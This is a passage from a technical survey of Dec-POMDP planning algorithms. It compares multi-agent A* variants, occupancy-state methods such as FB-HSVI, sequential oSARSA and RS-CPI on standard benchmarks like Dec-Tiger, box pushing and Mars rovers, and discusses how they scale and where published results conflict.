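| Horizon | Optimal value | GMAA*-ICE | RS-MAA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.03 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 6 | 10.38 | 16 | under 1 |
| 7 | 9.99 | – | 2 |
| 8 | 12.22 | – | 2 |
| 9 | 15.57 | – | 9 |
| 10 | 15.18 | – | 628 |
| 11 | 17.41 | – | 249 |
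| 12 | 20.76 | – | 762 |

The optimal values at horizons 6, 9 and 12 are two, three and four times 5.19, so repeating the three-step plan is optimal there. This pattern also explains why the heuristic works so well, because once the team opens a door, the observations the agents shared at the beginning are of no further use, and sharing them hardly raises the bound for later steps.

Clustering is essential to this result. Without it, RS-MAA* ran out of memory at horizon 7. Stopping the recursive calculations early also matters. When the 200-node limit was removed, RS-MAA* took 31 seconds instead of 2 at horizon 8 and ran out of memory at horizon 12.

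In Mars rovers, RS-MAA* reached horizon 9, while GMAA*-ICE stopped at 4. With six actions and eight observations per agent, computing Q_BG involves a factor of 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, and the MDP heuristic is too loose. GMAA*-ICE did better on the broadcast channel, where Q_BG is tight, and on the three-house firefighting problem. In box pushing at horizon 5, RS-MAA* ran out of memory with its standard settings but took six seconds with d = 2, so users may have to tune its settings to the problem.

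In 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still described RS-MAA* as the state-of-the-art exact solver. They extended it to teams that can sometimes communicate, using fast single-agent methods for the parts of the plan where the agents share what they know. In their version of Dec-Tiger at horizon 10, occasional communication raises the optimal value from 15.18 to 34.72, and constant communication raises it to 60.51. The searches with communication took less than a second, compared with 271 seconds for the search without it.

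### PF-MAA*: giving up the guarantee

Exact search still reaches horizons of only about a dozen steps in Dec-Tiger. "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*" (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) adapts small-step search to find approximate solutions for much longer horizons. Its algorithm, policy-finding MAA* (PF-MAA*), gives up optimality in two ways.

First, each agent acts only on the time step and a window of its last k observations. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 50, an agent could have 2⁴⁹ different histories before the last step, but with k = 3 it has only eight possible windows. The planner can, without further loss, merge windows that lead to the same beliefs.

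Second, the planner discards partial policies that cover too few steps for the number of expansions so far. The user sets a limit L, and each partial policy's progress measure rises by L for every step it completes. After N expansions, the planner drops any partial policy whose progress is below N. With L = 1,000, for instance, only those that cover at least the first ten steps remain after 10,000 expansions. The search therefore finishes within h × L expansions, but it may drop the start of the best policy.

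Since the planner no longer tries to prove optimality, its heuristic only has to rank good policies above bad ones and need not be tight. PF-MAA* looks one to three steps ahead and then assumes either that the agents see the state or that they earn the highest possible reward at every later step. This works badly when a good plan requires giving up reward early, as in a problem where two robots meet on a small grid.

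### Measuring what the approximation lost

The value of PF-MAA*'s policy is a lower bound on the optimum. Given an upper bound from another search, the policy can fall short of the optimum by at most the gap between the two bounds. Koops, Junges and Jansen compute such upper bounds with terminal reward MAA* (TR-MAA*), which reveals the state every few steps. The rest of the problem then starts from a known state. There are far fewer states than possible beliefs, so the planner can reuse results many times. Revealing the state less often gives a tighter bound but takes more computation.

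In box pushing at horizon 100, PF-MAA* found a policy worth 2,433.5. The upper bound is 2,453.4, so the policy is within 1 per cent of the optimum. With the MDP bound of 2,628.1, the possible loss would have been about 7 per cent.

The bounds are less informative in Dec-Tiger. At horizon 50, PF-MAA*'s best policy is worth 81.0 and the best known upper bound is 101.3, so the policy is only guaranteed to reach 80 per cent of the optimal value. The exact results for short horizons show that PF-MAA* fell at least 3.9 short of the optimum, because repeating the optimal three-step plan fifteen times and then following the optimal five-step plan is worth 15 × 5.19 + 7.03, or about 84.9.

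Koops, Junges and Jansen attribute the shortfall to the window, because better policies need k = 4, which makes the search space too large. But pruning also contributes. A policy that repeats the three-step plan fourteen times and then follows two optimal four-step plans is worth at least 82.2. Each agent needs at most three observations to follow this policy, so it was within the search space, but PF-MAA* did not find it.

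## Planning over occupancy states

MAA* and its successors evaluate each partial joint policy separately, so a bound computed for one does not help with another, even if both leave the team in almost the same situation. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way to share this information, and a longer article with the same title (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) developed the method further. Both papers describe the team's situation by its occupancy state, the probability distribution over states and joint histories that the joint policy so far produces.

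### The planner as a single agent

The planner knows the starting distribution b₀ and every rule it has given the agents, but it will not see what they observe. It can still compute the probability ξₜ(s, θ) that the world is in state s at step t and the agents have joint history θ. It then chooses a joint rule d, which gives each agent an action for each of its own local histories. The next occupancy state is

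ξₜ₊₁(s′, θo) = Σ ξₜ(s, θ) · T(s′ | s, d(θ)) · O(o | d(θ), s′),

where the sum runs over the states s, and θo is the history θ with the joint observation o added. The expected reward for the step is Σ ξₜ(s, θ) · R(s, d(θ)), summed over states and histories.

If both agents in Dec-Tiger listen once, the occupancy state has eight entries.

| What the agents heard | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
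| Both heard left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| Agent 1 heard left, agent 2 right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Agent 1 heard right, agent 2 left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Both heard right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

The agents might hear any of four pairs of sounds, but the planner always moves to this same occupancy state, because the state includes all four pairs with their probabilities. The transition is therefore deterministic, and the Dec-POMDP becomes a problem with a single decision-maker and a continuous set of states. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that an optimal solution to this problem is an optimal joint policy for the team.

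The joint rules keep the policy decentralised. After one listen, there are 81 of them. A planner that could choose a joint action for each pair of sounds would have 9⁴ = 6,561 options, but most of those would require an agent to know what its partner had heard.

An occupancy state differs from a POMDP belief in two ways. An agent updates a belief while acting, whereas only the planner uses occupancy states, and the agents carry out their rules without them. A belief also has a fixed length, while an occupancy state grows. In Dec-Tiger it has 32 entries after two steps and 524,288 after nine. (In teams with independent transitions, the planner can leave out the histories, which is why Markov policy search needed only a distribution over states.)

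### Why the value is convex

Suppose the planner fixes everything the team will do from step t onwards. Let w(s, θ) be the expected reward from then on if the state is s and the joint history is θ. The expected reward from occupancy state ξ is then Σ ξ(s, θ) · w(s, θ), which is linear in ξ. There are finitely many deterministic ways to continue, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions and is therefore piecewise linear and convex, like the upper surface in the coverage set algorithm.

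For example, suppose the tiger starts on the left with probability p, both agents have listened once, and one step remains. If p is at least 0.5, one of three joint rules is best.

| Joint rule | Value | Best for p between |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | 0.5 and 0.585 |
| Each opens the right door if it heard left, and otherwise listens | 45.0p − 28.3 | 0.585 and 0.868 |
| Both open the right door | 70p − 50 | 0.868 and 1 |

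Suppose the planner has solved the problem only at p = 0.5, where the value is −2, and at p = 1, where it is 20. At p = 0.75, the two rules it has found are worth −2 and 2.5, so the optimum is at least 2.5. Because the value is convex, the straight line between the two solved points gives an upper bound of 9, as in bilinear programming. The true value is about 5.4.

### Closing the gap between two bounds

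Feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI) uses such bounds to search for an optimal policy. It adapts heuristic search value iteration, which Smith and Simmons developed in 2004 for single-agent POMDPs.

The lower bound is the highest of a set of linear functions. The upper bound relies on the values stored for visited occupancy states. To bound the value at a new occupancy state ξ′, the planner finds the largest share c of a visited occupancy state ξ that ξ′ contains, which is the smallest ratio ξ′(s, θ)/ξ(s, θ) over the entries where ξ is positive. The bound is

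U(ξ′) = M(ξ′) + c · (U(ξ) − M(ξ)),

where M is the value if the team could see the state from then on. In the example, M is 20 everywhere. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.75 halves the entries for "tiger right", so c = 0.5 and the bound is 20 − 0.5 × 22 = 9, as before. The planner uses the visited occupancy state that gives the lowest bound.

The search then repeats the following steps.

1. Starting from b₀, the planner picks the joint rule with the highest sum of immediate reward and upper bound on the next occupancy state. It updates the upper bound, moves to that occupancy state, compresses it and continues in the same way.
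2. It ends the run at the horizon, or earlier if the two bounds meet at the current occupancy state. It also stops if the reward so far plus the upper bound is no higher than the value of the best complete policy found.
3. It goes back through the visited occupancy states and adds a linear function to the lower bound at each.
4. It starts another run, unless the bounds at b₀ have met.

In Dec-Tiger at horizon 2, listening first has the highest initial bound, −2 + 20 = 18. The first run leads to the occupancy state in the table above, where listening again is best, so the team has a policy worth −4. The second run starts with both agents opening the left door, which has a bound of −15 + 20 = 5. The agents then know nothing about the tiger, so listening is best, for a total of −17. Opening the right door together leads to the same occupancy state after compression, and the planner has already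 computed that state's value. Every other first step has a bound of −26 or less, so −4 is optimal.

FB-HSVI always terminates with an optimal policy, because only finitely many occupancy states can occur and each run either determines the value of at least one more or rules it out. If a user stops it early, the best policy found is within U − L of the optimum, where U and L are the upper and lower bounds at b₀.

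### Compressing the histories

FB-HSVI compresses each occupancy state in two stages, the first of which merges equivalent local histories, as lossless clustering does in tree search. For example, if one agent in Dec-Tiger opens a door while the other listens, the sounds carry no information, so the eight entries of 0.125 become two entries of 0.5, one for each position of the tiger.

The second stage shortens each remaining history to its last k actions and observations, starting with k = 0 and increasing k until the shortened histories preserve all the probabilities. This can leave more entries than clustering alone would, but it makes values easier to reuse. Clustering may group histories differently in each occupancy state, so the planner would have to compare whole probability distributions to match the groups. With shortened histories, it only has to compare the last k steps.

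The value function is convex over full occupancy states but not over compressed ones that describe histories in different ways, so FB-HSVI converts one description into another before it transfers a value. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the bounds remain valid, although the conversion can make them looser.

### Choosing the joint rule

Before the fourth step in Dec-Tiger, each agent can have any one of eight histories, so there are 43 million joint rules. To avoid listing them, FB-HSVI uses a constraint solver, as Markov policy search did, but with one variable for each agent and history instead of each agent and local state.

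After one listen with one step left, there are four variables and four pairs of sounds, and each pair has its own table of scores. If both agents heard left, opening the right door together contributes 0.36125 × 20 − 0.01125 × 50, or about 6.7. If agent 1 heard left and agent 2 heard right, the same joint action contributes about −1.9. Agent 1 heard left in both cases and must act the same way in both, so the solver searches for the assignment with the best total over all four tables. It can discard many combinations without evaluating each one.

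### Horizons solved

In 2013, Dibangoye and colleagues compared FB-HSVI with four exact methods: incremental policy generation, lossless policy compression, an integer programme and GMAA*-ICE. The table gives the longest horizon for which they list a running time. The fourth and fifth columns refer to the full version of FB-HSVI.

| Problem | Earlier methods | FB-HSVI without compression | FB-HSVI | Seconds at that horizon | Longest window (k) |
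|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 5 | 6 | 10 | 65.6 | 3 |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Meeting on a 2-by-2 grid | 4 | 7 | 9 | 71.4 | 4 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 8 | 10 | 168.5 | 3 |
| Mars rovers | 4 | 10 | 10 | 62.7 | 3 |

The times come from different machines and include computing the heuristics. (GMAA*-ICE reached horizon 6 in Dec-Tiger in the tests described earlier, which excluded that time.)

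Both refinements reduce running time. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, a version that listed every joint rule without compression took 9,164 seconds. The constraint solver reduced this to 2.7 seconds, and compression to 1.4. For the recycling robots at horizon 100, compression cut the time from 259 seconds to 2.9.

However, the box-pushing value at horizon 10 is doubtful. Dibangoye and colleagues report 220.45 as within 0.01 of the optimum, but RS-CPI later found a policy worth 223.78. Unless the two studies used different versions of the problem, 220.45 is too low.

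### One agent's rule at a time

Choosing a joint rule can still take a very long time, because the best rule for each agent depends on the others' rules. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) let the planner choose the rules one after another, which they call sequential central planning, although the agents still act simultaneously. In principle, the resulting joint rule is no worse, since maximising over all the rules at once gives the same result as maximising over agent 1's rule, then agent 2's, and so on.

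When the planner chooses a rule for agent 2, it treats the action already chosen for agent 1 as part of the state. The reward and observations come only after the planner has chosen the last agent's rule. A problem with n agents and h steps therefore becomes a sequence of nh decisions.

In return, each decision takes much less computation. If a linear function gives the value of everything that follows, each of the agent's histories adds a separate term to the total, so the planner can choose the best action for each history independently. Before the fourth step in Dec-Tiger, this takes 24 comparisons (8 histories × 3 actions) per agent and linear function, instead of a choice among 43 million pairs of rules. A backup takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions, whereas with simultaneous choice the time is doubly exponential in the number of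 steps in the worst case.

Part of the difficulty is now in the linear functions, because each one assumes a fixed plan for everything still to be chosen, including agent 2's rule for the same step. In the two-action game from the first section, a function that assumes agent 2 will choose A leads the planner to choose A for agent 1 as well, which gives a reward of 2. To find the reward of 6, the planner also needs a function that assumes agent 2 will choose B. In larger problems, an exact solution may need an enormous number of functions.

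Peralez and colleagues tested the idea with oSARSA, a learning algorithm that keeps only one linear function per decision. It sometimes tries random or simple rules, and sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a local optimum. It is guaranteed to approach the optimum only as running time grows without limit. The team compared a sequential version with a version that chose joint rules by integer programming, gave each an hour, and reported the best of three runs.

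With two agents, the sequential version did at least as well as the simultaneous version on every problem. In box pushing at horizon 100, it reached 2,366, compared with 1,895. But an hour was not always enough to find the optimum. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 20, both versions found policies worth 30.37, whereas repeating the optimal three-step plan five times and then following the optimal five-step plan earns about 32.98 (5 × 5.19 + 7.03).

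The difference is larger for bigger teams. The table gives values at horizon 10, with a dash where the method ran out of time. The last column gives the better result from two standard learning algorithms, A2C and independent Q-learning.

| Problem | Agents | Sequential | Simultaneous | Standard learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 11.29 | – | −9.82 |
| Tiger | 4 | 6.80 | – | −18.48 |
| Tiger | 5 | 2.41 | – | −126.62 |
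| Recycling robots | 4 | 108.92 | 105.96 | 57.70 |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 133.84 | 133.84 | 74.50 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 185.50 | – | 91.07 |
| Meeting on a 2-by-2 grid | 4 | 4.09 | – | 1.84 |

These policies can also be far from optimal. With five agents in the tiger problem, the sequential planner found a policy worth 3.84 at horizon 4 but only −5.43 at horizon 8. The team could instead run the four-step policy twice. Even if the tiger were more likely to be on one side after the first run, either the policy or its mirror image would earn at least 3.84 in the second, so the optimum at horizon 8 is at least 7.68.

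### When histories do not merge

Sequential planning makes it easier to choose a rule but does not make the occupancy state smaller. If five agents in the tiger problem listen nine times, the full occupancy state has 2 × 32⁹ entries, or about 70 trillion. Clustering reduces this to 200,000. Dibangoye and colleagues acknowledge that such savings are unlikely in problems without structure. In those problems, the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon.

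Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that the reduction to a single decision-maker is exact but moves the exponential complexity into the set of joint rules. If three agents each have eight possible private histories and four actions, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ joint rules for a single step. Garrido-Merchán therefore considers the approach practical mainly when agents have little private information. The approach also requires a known model, because the planner uses the transition and observation probabilities to update the occupancy state.

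A planner could merge histories that are only roughly equivalent, but it would then lose the guarantee of an optimal policy. In 2013, Dibangoye and colleagues proved that the loss is at most

h · D · (Rmax − Rmin),

where D is the total probability, added up over all steps, that compression assigns to the wrong entries. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 10, an error of 1 per cent at every step gives D = 0.1 and a possible loss of 10 × 0.1 × 121 = 121. Always listening is only about 35 below the optimum, so the bound could not even guarantee a policy as good as that.

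## The three strategies on the same problems

Three recent studies tested different kinds of solver on many of the same problems. Koops and colleagues tested PF-MAA*, which searches a tree of short-memory policies. Peralez and colleagues tested the sequential version of oSARSA, which plans over occupancy states. Sinha and colleagues tested RS-CPI, which improves small policy tables one agent at a time. All three studies also list published results for FB-HSVI, the occupancy-state method that aims to come within 0.01 of the optimum.

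The table gives the value of the best policy each solver found. For RS-CPI, it uses the best memory size tested, which is two memory states at horizon 10. The upper bounds come from Koops and colleagues.

| Problem | Horizon | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | oSARSA | RS-CPI | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 | 15.18 |
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | 28.75 | 29.12 | 30.37 | 31.58 | 38.28 |
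| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 170.91 | 152.04 | 206.44 |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.76 | – | 90.76 |
| Meeting on a 2-by-2 grid | 20 | 13.93 | 14.69 | 13.96 | – | 17.13 |
| Meeting on a 2-by-2 grid | 100 | 75.92 | 75.97 | 78.37 | – | 97.56 |
| Box pushing | 10 | 223.74 | 224.28 | 224.26 | 223.78 | 224.51 |
| Box pushing | 20 | 458.10 | 474.97 | 470.43 | 474.25 | 476.43 |
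| Box pushing | 100 | – | 2,433.51 | 2,366.21 | 2,421.33 | 2,453.43 |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 26.31 | 26.31 | 26.31 | 26.32 | 26.32 |
| Mars rovers | 20 | 52.13 | 49.37 | 52.32 | 52.36 | 52.71 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 255.18 | 253.93 | 265.73 |

No solver is best on every problem and horizon. PF-MAA* leads on box pushing but comes last on Mars rovers at the longer horizons. RS-CPI has the highest value in Dec-Tiger at horizon 20 and the lowest at horizon 100. The gap between the best policy in the table and the optimum also varies by problem. At horizon 100, the best policy is optimal to two decimal places on the broadcast channel, within 1 per cent of the optimum in box pushing and within 4 per cent in Mars rovers. It could be 17 per cent below the optimum in Dec-Tiger and 20 per cent below in the meeting problem.

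### Hardware, time limits and versions

The running times are much harder to compare than the values because the studies used different hardware and time limits. Koops and colleagues used an Apple M1 Ultra and gave PF-MAA* three quick runs of up to 60 seconds each and three thorough runs of up to 600 seconds each. Peralez and colleagues gave oSARSA an hour on one 1.8 GHz core. Both studies had 16 GB of memory. Koops and colleagues copied the FB-HSVI values from its authors' publications because no implementation was available. Sinha and colleagues concede that the competing solvers find their best policies sooner than RS-CPI.

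The next table gives the times for PF-MAA* and for the upper bounds at horizon 100, in seconds.

| Problem | Quick runs, value | Time | Thorough runs, value | Time | Time for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 169.30 | 4 | 170.91 | 123 | 120 |
| Broadcast channel | 90.74 | 2 | 90.76 | 32 | 1 |
| Meeting on a 2-by-2 grid | 75.97 | 16 | Out of memory | – | 120 |
| Box pushing | 2,431.40 | 9 | 2,433.51 | 401 | 963 |
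| Mars rovers | 221.97 | 13 | 234.06 | about 1,290 | 223 |

The searches for upper bounds started with the value of PF-MAA*'s best policy, which gave them some advantage. A good starting value can halve the running time and cut peak memory use to a quarter.

The published figures conflict on two problems. In the meeting problem, Koops and colleagues list FB-HSVI's value of 6.03 at horizon 9, while Peralez and colleagues list it at horizon 10, so the two studies probably count steps differently. An extra step can't reduce the value of this problem, so oSARSA's 78.37 would still beat PF-MAA*'s 75.97. In box pushing, Peralez and colleagues list FB-HSVI's value as 636.28 at horizon 40 and report that oSARSA beats it by about 305. Koops and colleagues list 636.28 at horizon 30 and 774.14 at horizon 40. If Koops and colleagues' figures are right, oSARSA's lead at horizon 40 is only about 167.

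### How each strategy scales

| | Domain assumptions | Restricted policy classes | Pruned global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents | Slow growth if few agents share each reward or agents are interchangeable | Exponential | Exponential or worse |
| Longer horizon | From linear to doubly exponential | Linear per pass | Doubly exponential in the worst case |
| More states | Polynomial in local states | Polynomial | Polynomial for each backup |
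| More observations | No extra cost if agents see their local states | Polynomial | Exponential or worse |
| Guarantee | Often optimal, if the assumption holds | Local optimum within the class | Optimal, if pruning is sound and the search finishes |
| Typical failure | The assumption is false | Poor local optimum or too little memory | Out of time or memory |

A domain assumption can limit how fast the work grows as agents are added. For example, the global optimal algorithm for sensor networks does the same extra work for each sensor added to a row. Restricted policies keep each agent's table small, but the planner evaluates all the tables together, so the number of combinations multiplies with each added agent. A global search also has to handle joint histories. In the tiger problem at horizon 10, even sequential oSARSA ran out of time with six agents.

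A rover that sees its own local state needs only one more table for each step added to the horizon, whereas a sensor with noisy readings still needs a policy tree. RS-CPI also adds one table per agent and step. For global search, Koops (2024) points out in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* that classical MAA* always takes doubly exponential time, because it fixes the actions for a whole step at once. Small-step search avoids the branching this causes, but its tree is exponentially tall. Without merging histories, it would need 2,046 decisions to complete one joint policy for Dec-Tiger at horizon 10.

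The number of states matters least when the planner can work with local states. Ten rovers, each with 50 local states, have 500 local states in total but about 10¹⁷ joint states. RS-CPI and global search both consider pairs of current and next states, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the work.

An agent that sees its local state has no separate observations to plan for. With a restricted policy, each additional possible observation adds one table entry per memory state at every step. With full histories, going from five possible observations to ten raises the number of local histories before the tenth step from about two million to a billion.

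Some solvers have weaker guarantees than others that use the same strategy. IDPP relies on a domain assumption but is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, and PF-MAA* is a global search with no guarantee of optimality.

When a domain assumption is false, the plan may fail as soon as one robot blocks another. When a restricted search gives a poor result, the user may not know whether to add memory or try more starting points. A global search that fails usually stops before finishing. In box pushing, exact search with RS-MAA* got no further than horizon 10, and at longer horizons it could not compute even its least demanding heuristic within the memory limit.

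### Choosing a method for a team of robots

Suppose two warehouse robots share narrow aisles, so either can block the other. Each robot has ten positions, four actions and five possible observations, so the team has 100 states, as many as in box pushing. Global search is a good choice for a ten-step plan. In box pushing at that horizon, the best policy's value is within about 0.1 per cent of the upper bound.

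At 100 steps, exact search is no longer practical, but PF-MAA*, oSARSA and RS-CPI remain usable, and TR-MAA* can supply an upper bound. At 2,000 steps, small policies look safest. On the recycling-robots problem at that horizon, RS-CPI with two memory states scored 6,154.56 and PF-MAA* scored 6,154.94, which matches the upper bound. But that problem has only four states, so the warehouse would be a harder test. If the robots never stop, they need finite-state controllers.

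Adding robots creates difficulties sooner than adding steps. Four robots have 10,000 states and 256 joint actions, so a full table of transition probabilities has 25.6 billion entries and would not fit in 16 gigabytes. The largest team Peralez and colleagues tested was seven recycling robots, whose table needs about 36 million entries. They report that even loading such problems becomes cumbersome, and suggest factored models, which describe each agent's part separately.

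With 12 robots, the choice depends on how they interact:

- If they can still block each other, none of the exact methods is practical. The planner could restore independence by reserving each aisle for one robot at a time.
- If each robot has its own aisle, knows its position and shares a few tasks with its neighbours, the coverage sets stay small. The final step of combining them is untested for large teams.
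- If the robots have noisy sensors and only neighbours share rewards, FANS is a candidate. It has handled 15 sensors, but at horizon 3.
- Counting interchangeable robots does not help, because they are in different places.

Better cameras can also make planning harder. If the original two robots had 1,000 possible observations each, there would be a billion possible windows of three observations per robot, so PF-MAA* would work only if most of these windows never occurred or could be merged. RS-CPI with two memory states would need only 2,000 entries per robot and step, but it would have to evaluate 400 million combinations of state, observations and memory. If movements and sensors are reliable, IDPP is the better option. You et al. built test problems for it with thousands of observations per agent.

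### Solvers that combine the strategies

Many of the solvers already use more than one strategy.

| Solver | Domain assumption | Limit on policies | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANS | Only neighbours share rewards | Finite-state controllers | Branch and bound |
| Markov policy search | Independent agents | None beyond what the assumption justifies | Upper and lower bounds |
| IDPP | Deterministic world | Finite-state controllers | Alternating best response |
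| PF-MAA* | None | Last k observations | Pruned A* search |
| FB-HSVI | None | Window that grows until nothing is lost | Bounds over occupancy states |

A solver can also find structure that its user hasn't specified. Koops and colleagues counted how many groups of three-observation windows an agent had to distinguish under a good ten-step policy. In the meeting problem on a 3-by-3 grid, there are 729 possible windows, of which at most 111 occur at any one step. Merging equivalent windows leaves nine, one for each position, as the theory of independent agents predicts. On the broadcast channel, merging reduces eight windows to one. Compared with only leaving out impossible windows, merging made the search eight times faster on the 3-by-3 grid and 50 times faster on the broadcast channel. In Dec-Tiger, the solver merged no windows, and the attempt added about 50 per cent to the running time.

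Building in the assumption from the start can still make solving faster. Markov policy search solved the 3-by-3 meeting problem exactly at horizon 1,000 in 34 seconds. At horizon 100, the thorough runs of PF-MAA* took over 20 minutes and found a policy worth 94.35, just below the upper bound of 94.38.

Some of a solver's success may have little to do with its main strategy. When Peralez and colleagues removed the simple policies that oSARSA sometimes follows while exploring, its value at horizon 100 fell from 2,366 to 791 in box pushing but rose from 78.37 to 82.14 in the 2-by-2 meeting problem. Differences of a few per cent between solvers are therefore weak evidence that one strategy is better than another. The comparison between sequential and simultaneous planning is still fair, because both versions of oSARSA used these policies.

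### What the benchmarks leave out

All five problems in the results table have two agents. Sinha and colleagues found that two of the largest, box pushing and Mars rovers, need very little memory. At horizon 100, RS-CPI's reactive policy earns 252.63 in Mars rovers, more than the history-based policies that FB-HSVI and PF-MAA* found. In box pushing it earns 2,228.57, or 91 per cent of the upper bound. A high score on either problem may be weak evidence that a method would work for a team whose members have to remember an early observation for a long time.

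The long horizons are also less demanding than they look. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, a team can earn 170.91 by following the optimal three-step plan 32 times and the optimal four-step plan once, and PF-MAA* and oSARSA do no better. Horizon 20 is a stricter test, because none of the four solvers matches the 32.98 that a team can earn by repeating short optimal plans. Box pushing resets after each delivery, so doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the best value, from 1,209.80 to 2,433.51.

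One possible defence of these benchmarks is that a simple policy may still be hard to find. In box pushing at horizon 100, the learning algorithms A2C and independent Q-learning earned only 600 and 560, far less than the reactive policy. They had to learn by trial and error, but even with the full model, RS-CPI earned only 753 without its risk-seeking and conservative updates.

Small problems also make it possible to catch mistakes. FB-HSVI's published upper bound for box pushing at horizon 10 is 223.75, but PF-MAA* found a policy worth 224.28. Koops and colleagues checked their policy values with separate code and concluded that some of FB-HSVI's bounds are invalid. Such an error could easily go unnoticed on a problem too large for any solver to get near the optimum.

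Problems with two agents are not necessarily easy either, since the general problem is already NEXP-complete for two. The 2-by-2 meeting problem has only 16 states, yet at horizon 100 a wide gap remains between the value of the best policies and the upper bound.

The defence is weaker on team size. Peralez and colleagues extended several problems to between three and seven agents, but only up to horizon 10. With seven recycling robots, the best values at horizons 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are 45.5, 80.5, 115.5, 150.5 and 185.5. Every two extra steps add 35, which suggests the robots settle into a fixed routine almost immediately.
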